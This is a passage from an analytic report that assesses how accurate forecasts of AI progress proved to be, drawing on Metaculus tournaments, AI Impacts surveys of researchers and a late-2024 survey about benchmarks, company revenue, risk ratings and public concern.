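Luck probably doesn't explain the numeric results. When Metaculus resampled its 88 questions, the community did as badly as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time. But the baseline, which spreads probability evenly across a question's range, is easy to beat if the question's writer has chosen a wide range. If the record on a benchmark is 85% and has risen a point a year, anyone can do better than spreading probability evenly from 50% to 100%. The analysis shows that the community knew roughly where the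 answers would be. It doesn't show whether the community did better than a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues", because it didn't include that comparison.

### The AI Progress tournament

The 0.237 and 0.207 figures don't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder that had commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, examined that question in June 2023. The forecasts came from a tournament with prize money and 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously. The study scored the weighted Metaculus prediction at the time each question closed, in 2020 or 2021, so all of these forecasts were made before 2022.

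The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on the site. This score measures how much better a forecast did than an even spread across the question's range, which scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Even a perfect forecaster would not reach 100%. For the sum of two fair dice, for example, a forecast of the true probabilities scores above zero only when the total is from 5 to 9, which happens two-thirds of the time.

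The comparison with 2.17 is not quite fair to the tournament, because its questions closed between four months and two years before they resolved, while many Metaculus questions stay open until shortly before the answer is known. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier series of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, averaging 1.766 on its 11 numeric questions. The gap could reflect better forecasters or easier questions, but 11 questions are too few to tell.

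Errors in opposite directions cancelled out across the 69 forecasts, so their average misleadingly showed no bias. Open Philanthropy measured the direction of error by finding the percentile of each forecast at which the actual result fell, reversing the scale for questions where lower numbers meant more progress. Unbiased forecasts would average about 50. A higher average means forecasters underestimated progress, and a lower one means they overestimated it.

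| Subject | Questions | Average percentile of the result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | Underprediction |
| Economics | 10 | 37 | Slight overprediction, could be chance |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 | Overprediction |
| Publications | 17 | 23 | Overprediction |

In the same tournament, the same users underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests and overestimated growth in the hardware and research behind them. This may mean that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged. Open Philanthropy considered this explanation but had doubts, because several of the other measures have little to do with AI progress.

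The questions about computing power, for example, are weak evidence of how fast people thought AI would improve. Several concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little role in training AI. The two largest misses were about how much graphics-chip performance a dollar would buy. Forecasters expected 63 points per dollar in June 2021 and 69 in January 2022, but the actual figures were 41 and 23. They were wrong about chip prices, which had risen because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

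On a more relevant hardware question, forecasters predicted the largest amount of computing anyone would use to train an AI system by February 2023. Their median forecast was 81% too high. The date affected this result too, because the question resolved a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The forecasts of publications were wrong for a simpler reason. Forecasters expected the number of AI papers to keep growing exponentially, as it had been. For papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, the median forecast was about 9,600 and the actual number was about 8,100. Among the economic questions, the largest miss was on the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in February 2023. The median forecast was 75% too high after share prices slumped, though few people would call that slump a slowdown in AI.

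The underprediction on benchmarks deserves more weight, but it was also limited. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, forecasters expected almost no improvement in the four months to June 2021. Their median forecast was 57.4, and the best system reached 58.7. The miss was only 1.3 points, but the forecast was so narrow that the result fell at its 97th percentile. The Hypermind forecasters' miss on MATH was almost 30 times as large.

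The benchmark errors also depended on the target date. On average, the results fell at the 77th percentile for questions about June 2021, the 65th for January 2022, and the 47th for February 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress at the shorter horizons, but not at a horizon of almost two years. A likely reason is that forecasters facing a near deadline saw weeks pass without a new record and concluded that none was coming, while those looking further ahead relied more on the trend.

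There are only about 11 benchmark questions for each date, so this pattern is suggestive at best. Several of the 2023 questions excluded systems trained on extra data, which lowered the results, and researchers may have stopped trying to improve on some old benchmarks. The record on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that was once a popular test for AI, did not change. Without these problems, the 2023 forecasts might have looked more like underpredictions. None of the 32 questions was about MATH or MMLU.

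The tournament's 80% intervals were also too narrow, containing 68% of the 69 results. Eight results came in above the intervals, all of them on benchmarks, and 14 came in below. Good calibration would have put about seven on each side. The forecasts were moderately miscalibrated overall, more through overprediction than underprediction.

The 69 questions provide fewer than 69 independent tests, because the same benchmarks recur at two or three dates and the publication questions cover a handful of fields over overlapping periods. The analyses by Dillon, Metaculus and Open Philanthropy also overlap, so their agreement that the errors went in both directions is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

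### Forecasts made since 2023

All this evidence concerns forecasts made before 2023, except for a few questions in Metaculus' own analysis that were still open early that year. No published analysis seems to separate Metaculus' AI forecasts by the date users made them. The track-record page lets readers select AI questions and choose when in a question's life to score them, but a category average mixes forecasts from many years.

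Metaculus's more recent publications don't cover its accuracy on AI questions. *Less Noise, More Truth* gives evidence of accuracy on elections, the pandemic and a general forecasting contest, in which the community prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. The contest results suggest that the community remained a strong forecaster in general, but neither they nor its 2023 score of 0.126 on all questions shows that it forecast AI well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews how well AI systems forecast world events.

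Some later questions have resolved, including Metaculus's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The question drew forecasts from 293 people and resolved "no". A forecaster who gave it a 5% chance would have done better than one who gave it 60%, but one question can't show whether low or high forecasts were more common across the site. The most famous questions were still open in a 2026 Metaculus listing, so they can't yet be used to judge accuracy. The community's median date in that listing was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one.

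Someone could do the missing calculation with data that Metaculus already keeps. In 2021, Dillon downloaded the history of the community prediction for each of his questions and published his code. Metaculus still supplies this recency-weighted forecast and each question's status through its API, although it has changed the field names. The calculation should use the community prediction because the separate Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their track records, stops in November 2024.

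One would first collect every AI question whose deadline has passed, including those where nothing happened, and mark which answer means more progress. One would then take the forecast that stood a fixed time before each deadline, say 180 days, and group it as earlier or later by its date. A fixed interval works better than Dillon's quarter of the question's life, which could be three weeks on one question and three years on another. Questions asking when something will happen would need to be converted into yes-or-no forecasts, using the probability the community gave to the event happening by a set day. Otherwise the later group would contain only the events that came early.

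Researchers would then need to measure both the size and the direction of each group's errors, separately for questions on benchmarks, hardware, publications and economics. They would also need to score the simple forecasts "no change" and "the trend continues" on the same questions.

Even then, a modest improvement would be difficult to detect. Suppose each group had 64 independent yes-or-no questions, and forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities of 25% or 75% to all of them. Luck alone would give the difference between the two groups' Brier scores a standard deviation of about 0.04. An improvement from 0.207 to 0.17 would be smaller than that. Metaculus posed more than 300 questions to rank AI forecasters reliably, as it explains in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*. Comparing forecasts of AI progress from before and after 2022 would probably require a few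 hundred questions in each group.

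## How have surveys of AI researchers held up?

AI researchers' forecasts from before and after the end of 2022 are easier to compare than those on Metaculus, because AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has asked researchers nearly the same questions in both periods. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI ran twice in the earlier period, in 2016 and 2022, and twice in the later one, in 2023 and 2024. The survey also recorded predictions by ordinary researchers, which Steinhardt didn't have when he guessed at his colleagues' accuracy.

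The survey drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 results came out in 2026. In the first two waves, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it included people from six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of those reached in 2023 took part, for a $50 reward. Respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain much of the change between waves.

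Low response could still have made the dates slightly later than a fully representative sample would have given. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate and expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### From three answers to one date

Survey respondents estimate when named tasks will become "feasible", meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. The 2023 survey had 39 such tasks. Each respondent saw four, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

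Half the respondents, chosen at random, answer in the "fixed-probabilities" form, estimating how many years it will take until a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half answer in the "fixed-years" form, estimating the probability that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how these become a single forecast. Let F(t) be the probability that a task will be feasible within t years. For each respondent, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and have two adjustable parameters. They choose the parameters that make this sum as small as possible:

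(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

They then average the respondents' curves, year by year, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. People usually call that year the survey's median, although it may not be a year that any respondent named.

Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. The survey also asks about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent asked for a year expected a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent asked for a probability gave 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After curves were fitted to the answers and averaged, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first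 group and 34 for the second. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate and gives them equal weight. The gap also appears for narrower milestones such as automating retail sales, where about 85% of those asked for a year put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance by 2043.

The pooling method also matters, because a few extreme answers move a mean more than a median. Adamczewski found that, on every milestone he checked, averaging gives a higher pooled curve in the near future and a lower one in the far future than taking medians does. The type of curve fitted to each respondent's answers matters less. A gamma distribution can't always pass through three points, and in one bad case the fit changed a respondent's 90% within 150 years to 99.98%, but such distortions have little effect on the pooled result.

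The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. A separate question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event as being able to do every task. In 2023 the pooled date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski got 2073 by combining both questions and taking medians.

These human-level dates can't be scored yet, but they show how researchers' views moved. The date for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 wave and 2060 in the 2022 wave. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally put the 2022 figure at 2059. The date then fell by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An error of two or three years could easily come from how AI Impacts asked its questions and pooled the answers, but an error of 25 years on a single task is much harder to explain that way.

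### Tasks that researchers expected too late, and too early

The table lists tasks from the survey that AI has since achieved. The number in parentheses is the error in years, positive if the forecast date was too late and negative if it was too early. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Task | Achieved | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
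| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2020 (+1) | already done | already done |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2024 (+3) | already done | already done |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2026 (+3) | already done | already done |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2025 | 2050 (+25) | 2033 or earlier (+8 at most) | – |
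| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2026 | not asked | 2050 (+24) | about 2054 (+28) |

The achievement dates involve some judgment. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex was writing short Python functions from descriptions. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The best human score on that paper was 90.

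The 2023 figure for the Putnam is only an upper limit, because Grace and colleagues name the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and the Putnam isn't among them. The table has no column for 2022, but across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 2022 dates were on average one year later than the 2023 dates.

The four forecasts from 2016 were too late by an average of eight years, mostly because of the Putnam. The other three were too late by an average of a little over two years. A table of finished tasks also leaves out unfinished tasks that researchers expected too early, so it makes them look more cautious than they were.

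Some tasks have taken longer than researchers expected. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022, and AI to beat human novices at half of all Atari games, after only 20 minutes of practice, by about 2023. In their report on the late-2023 survey, Grace and colleagues still listed both as future achievements that would be signs of substantial progress. The 2016 respondents therefore expected progress too soon in robotics and in learning from little experience. They expected it a few years too late in writing and programming, and decades too late in mathematics.

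Researchers made only small changes to their task forecasts after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. The forecast for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved much more. In 2016 researchers expected AI to do this by 2049. By 2023 the date was about 2030, and AI Impacts reports that the expected wait had fallen by more than half since the 2022 survey. In mathematics, where later forecasts would be most wrong, the fixed-probabilities answers about when AI would prove theorems publishable in a top journal hardly changed between 2022 and 2023.

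### Three tasks expected by 2028

Grace and colleagues singled out three tasks that the 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, producing a song that could pass as a new one by a famous artist, and fine-tuning a language model.

The website task asks AI to build a site's pages, server and secure payment system from a set of specifications, with no further human input. In 2025, companies such as Replit and Lovable were already selling AI agents that build web applications with payments from a written description. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a more general measure, based on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. By April 2026, the best systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability.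 Building a small online shop that passes card payments to an existing provider takes about that long. Someone could dispute whether the result is secure, but April 2026 seems a reasonable latest date for when AI could do this task, which makes the forecast about two years too late.

In the language-model task, an AI given a one-sentence instruction has to download an open model and train it further to improve its score on a benchmark chosen in advance. In December 2025 researchers in Tübingen released PostTrainBench, which tests almost exactly this by giving an AI agent a small open model, one graphics chip and ten hours. The best agents raised the models' scores well above their starting point, but not as far as the models' makers had. The survey question requires only an improvement, so this task, too, was done at least two years early.

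The result for the song is less clear. The song has to be one that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in which 97% failed to tell fully AI-made music from human music. But these were members of the general public, and the songs weren't imitations of a particular artist. The leading music generators, Suno and Udio, block requests that name an artist, and record labels sued both companies in 2024, so nobody has much reason to run the test in public. AI can probably do this by now, but no public demonstration shows when it became possible.

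Even if all three count, this is weak evidence that the 2023 forecasts were too late overall. A calibrated 50% date should be too late about half the time, so three independent ones would all be too late about one time in eight.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

The question that AI Impacts added in 2023 describes taking "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and solving one "without more input from humans". Its two example lists are the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and a published collection of unsolved problems for the 21st century. Solving one problem from any comparable list would count, so the task is easier than solving a Millennium Prize problem, which is how people often describe it.

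In October 2023 respondents expected this task to take 27 years, longer than any other in the survey. According to Todd, the December 2024 survey put the date at about 2054, roughly four years later than the previous estimate. That difference could be noise, but respondents clearly hadn't generally come to expect results in mathematics sooner, even though AI systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

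In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, in work that OpenAI published. This Millennium Prize problem asks whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Before that autumn, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

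Researchers surveyed in October 2023 expected to wait 27 years, but the wait was just under three. Those surveyed in December 2024 expected about 29 years and waited 21 months, so their error on this question was larger even though they had more information.

The survey's method explains some of the gap. If the two forms of question differed here by as much as they did for high-level machine intelligence, using only the fixed-probabilities answers would have moved the 2023 survey's date from 2050 to about 2042, which would still have been about 16 years too late.

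People who followed AI more closely did better, but they still underestimated its progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. "Substantially assist" is a lower bar than the survey's, so the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable. If the chance had been the same each year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 6% chance of it happening in the first year, as it did.

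Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, and he calls it "woefully off". He says he was wrong because he hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and because he had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. It was reasonable in 2025 to suspect such a gap, because mathematics benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already solved. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still been wrong about research.

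Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it correctly, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt makes many public predictions, so one correct forecast doesn't show much skill, but it does show that the outcome could be imagined a year ahead.

### Who decides whether a task is feasible?

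Unlike Metaculus, AI Impacts names no judge or source to settle its questions. It kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, whether or not its own researchers thought AI had achieved it. Respondents who think a task is already feasible can answer "zero years", while others may think it is a decade away. The pooled 2023 dates for the older tasks therefore partly reflect disagreement about what AI could already do.

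The definition of "feasible" would also fail the Clairvoyance Test, because someone who could see everything that every laboratory ever did would still not know what one of them could have done in a year if it had tried. Completing a task establishes only the latest date by which it became feasible. That date can be up to a year before completion, because the lab then finished the task within a year. On this reading, solving a famous open problem was already feasible by about September 2025, nine months after respondents in December 2024 forecast it for 2054. Applying the same rule to the other achieved tasks would increase every error in the table by up to a year.

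When a forecast missed by only a few years, such disputes can determine whether it counts as too early or too late. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II by about 2022, using only video of the screen. In October 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. A lenient judge would say the task was feasible then, which makes the forecast three years too late. A strict judge would object that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players and received data directly from the game instead of from video. DeepMind then moved on to other work, and if nobody met the full conditions by 2022, the strict judge would score the forecast as too early.

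Autonomy is also disputed. Many of the tasks added in 2023 must be done without further human input, and people can disagree about how much a researcher contributes by choosing the problem, restarting a failed attempt or tidying up a proof. The question about publishable theorems is stricter because AI must also come up with the theorems, and do all this routinely. Respondents gave a date of 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2045 in the 2023 survey. The 2026 results show that AI can prove theorems of the required quality, but work on a problem that mathematicians posed in 1859 is no evidence that AI can choose its own problems.

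These objections make little difference for the famous open problems. Even if the 2026 proofs don't count because people helped, and AI doesn't produce one entirely alone until 2030, the December 2024 forecast will still be 24 years too late.

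## How close were the forecasts made in late 2024 for the end of 2025?

AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It was smaller than AI Impacts' survey and mostly covered numbers that anyone could look up a year later. Respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, the revenue of three AI companies, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are, and the level of public concern about AI. All the answers are later forecasts, with a horizon of about a year, close to the ten months of Hypermind's first round.

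The median forecasts of benchmark scores were a little too low on average, though some were too high. The median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure.

### Who answered

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Several well-known forecasters shared their answers publicly, which may have brought in some of their followers. After filtering, the data covered 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Eli Lifland had taken part in the Hypermind contest and by then worked at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

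Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the results in early 2026, written with the organizers. About 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey's definition covered only cognitive tasks, but these dates are still much earlier than 2047, the date AI Impacts got from researchers in 2023 for all tasks. Three-quarters of respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

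The forecasters were mostly junior people who followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate researchers in general were. But where they underestimated progress, most other people probably underestimated it more.

### Five benchmark scores

Each forecast in the table is the median of the respondents' own median predictions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
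|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | Simple everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

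RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 means no improvement on the code supplied and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the sums are:

Mean signed error = (7.1 − 20 − 12.6 − 0.7) ÷ 4 = −6.6 points

Mean absolute error = (7.1 + 20 + 12.6 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 10.1 points

The forecasts were too low by 6.6 points on average, but this bias accounts for only 43 of the mean squared error of 152. The other 109 comes from variance. Adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have removed just over a quarter of the squared error. A forecast of no change from the scores in the table would have missed by 40 points on average, so the respondents knew a good deal about where the scores were heading.

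Four benchmarks are a small sample, and Cybench accounts for half of the total absolute error. Without it, the mean signed error is about −2 points. Benchmark scores also tend to move together, as they did in the 2022 tournament, so the four results are close to a single test of whether people could predict the pace of one year's progress.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found two likely causes of the Cybench miss. Some respondents relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because doing so would invite scrutiny.

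The survey probably also contributed to the error. The organizers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. If they had added the same gain to the correct starting score, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the error.

The overprediction on SWE-bench Verified was also partly due to some respondents starting from too high a score. They argued that the record was already 72% and that scores climb quickly at that stage. That figure came from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Binksmith and colleagues explain that it did not count because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem and the question accepted only one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. Other respondents reasoned from the older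 55%, which would have lowered the median.

Faults in the benchmark may have held the scores down too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as a test that requires a new function to have a name the problem never mentions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, which is below a forecast of 88%.

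Epoch AI had doubted this explanation before the audit came out. It cited estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and its own finding that models had collectively solved 87% of them. The audit suggests that the explanation and Epoch AI's finding could both be right, because models may have solved some faulty problems from memory. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling a detail from the software's release notes.

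Scores later rose above the ceiling. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives a score of 93.9% for an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The survey's forecast of 88% therefore came true at most a little over three months late, although memorized solutions may account for some of the gain. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, *AI 2027* was further off, with a forecast of 85% by the middle of 2025.

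Epoch AI first put the best OSWorld score at 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. With the first figure, the mean absolute error across the four benchmarks would be 8.5 points instead of 10.1.

OSWorld also changed after the forecasts were made. In July 2025 its makers revised most of the task instructions and the code that checks the answers. In a separate review, Epoch AI warns that fixing faulty tasks can make models appear to improve when they haven't, and that about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which can become harder or easier without notice. Respondents in January 2025 were forecasting scores on a test that was probably a little harder than the one used for the result. Some of the 12.6 points may therefore come from changes to the benchmark, though nobody has measured how many.

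The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was very close to the result of 1.13, but that result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them, which would mean the forecast was too low. A few respondents predicted scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible average.

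### What happened when OpenAI announced o3

When OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024, the math benchmark FrontierMath was less than two months old, and no earlier model had scored above 2% on it. The survey's organizers estimated o3's score at 24% after allowing for how much the model cost to run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

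The median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 was announced was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result, and the median made afterward was about 10 points above it. That puts the medians at roughly 11% and 51%. Epoch AI gives these gaps as "30%" and "10%", but they must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

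The survey's headline forecast of 40% was therefore less than a point from the result largely by luck. A smaller group of respondents gave forecasts that were far too low, a larger group gave forecasts that were somewhat too high, and the errors cancelled. If the survey had opened on Christmas Day, its FrontierMath forecast would probably have been about 10 points too high. With the other three errors unchanged, the mean absolute error would have been about 12 points.

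On this benchmark, the news reduced the forecasts' error by about two-thirds, but left them too high instead of too low. People who had just watched a score jump from 2% to 24% seem to have expected more such jumps. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the best score to pass 50% clearly by the end of the year, and he would have considered even 75% reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were rated at undergraduate or graduate level. Those ratings did not predict well which problems a model could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

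Part of the overprediction came from a change in who ran the tests. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the result of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so respondents who extended the trend from 24% started about five points too high by Epoch AI's measure.

The result is also uncertain by more than the 0.7 points between it and the forecast. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Models in 2025 may have lost points for correct answers because the answer key was wrong. The 2025 forecast was close to the official score, but it is harder to tell how close it was to the models' actual ability.

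### Were the intervals wide enough?

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and roughly 35% to 40% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Epoch AI counted how many of these intervals contained the result.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
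| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

These shares are harder to interpret than the usual coverage, which follows one forecaster over many questions. Here many forecasters answer the same question, so a single surprising result can fall outside a large share of their intervals. Even a group of perfectly calibrated forecasters would score well below 80% on some questions and well above it on others, though their average over many questions should be near 80%.

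The average over the five benchmarks is 81%, which is about the best possible. The average over all seven questions is 77%, and the revenue question lowers it the most. The OSWorld figure may be slightly out of date, because the discussion in the same appendix is still about the earlier result of 66.3%.

In the Metaculus tournament of 2020 and 2021, 80% intervals contained only 68% of results, so forecasters may have become better at judging their uncertainty about benchmarks. But the Metaculus intervals came from a combined forecast, while the late-2024 intervals came from individuals, who disagree with one another and can be wrong in different ways. People who fill in an optional interval may also be more careful than those who skip it. Seven questions about one year are too few to rule out that the forecasters were overconfident and the year was fairly predictable.

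On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of individual forecasters' intervals did not contain the actual score. Many of those intervals probably came from people who answered before o3 was announced and saw no realistic chance of a score near 40%.

### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

Forecasters in the survey underpredicted revenue by a larger proportion than any other amount. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue here means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

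Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole year, which would be lower than annualized revenue because the companies were growing so fast. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI checked, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to full-year revenue, and 22 were unclear. The survey gave its starting figures as annualized revenue, so anyone who multiplied those by an expected growth rate would have forecast annualized revenue whether or not they understood the term.

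An outdated starting figure caused a larger error. The survey put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low, because revenue rose to about 4.8 times its level at the end of 2024. In proportional terms, the outdated figure explains about half of the miss, and growth that respondents didn't foresee explains the rest.

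The survey's questions about risk used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before applying any safeguards. Respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise above that of o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model from September 2024.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
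| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

The three probability forecasts that have resolved have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The expected number of ratings to rise was 1.55 out of three, and all three rose. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, all three would rise about 12% of the time, so this is only mild evidence that the probabilities were too low.

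Nearly two-thirds of that score comes from the question about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void this question, because OpenAI had replaced its framework the month before and now tracked these dangers differently. The organizers later resolved it "yes". If they had voided it, the average Brier score would have been 0.14, and the record would have looked respectable instead of poor.

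Many respondents explained the low probability by arguing that a model would struggle to help an expert invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the "high" rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and few respondents expected that.

Respondents overestimated how worried the public would become. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% gave an answer that Gallup classed as advances in computers or technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some respondents had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to increase concern sharply.

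This miss is weaker evidence than the one on revenue. Gallup polls about 1,000 people at a time, so 0.6% is about six people, and many forecasters seem to have picked a small round number. Overpredicting public concern also differs from overpredicting AI progress, because AI can improve quickly while voters worry more about prices or immigration.

Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmarks better than real-world effects because they had more good data to extrapolate from. The revenue miss fits this explanation because the data in the survey were months old. Accuracy on benchmarks may therefore not carry over to the questions people care about most, such as how much of AI research AI can do by itself.

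### How individual forecasters did

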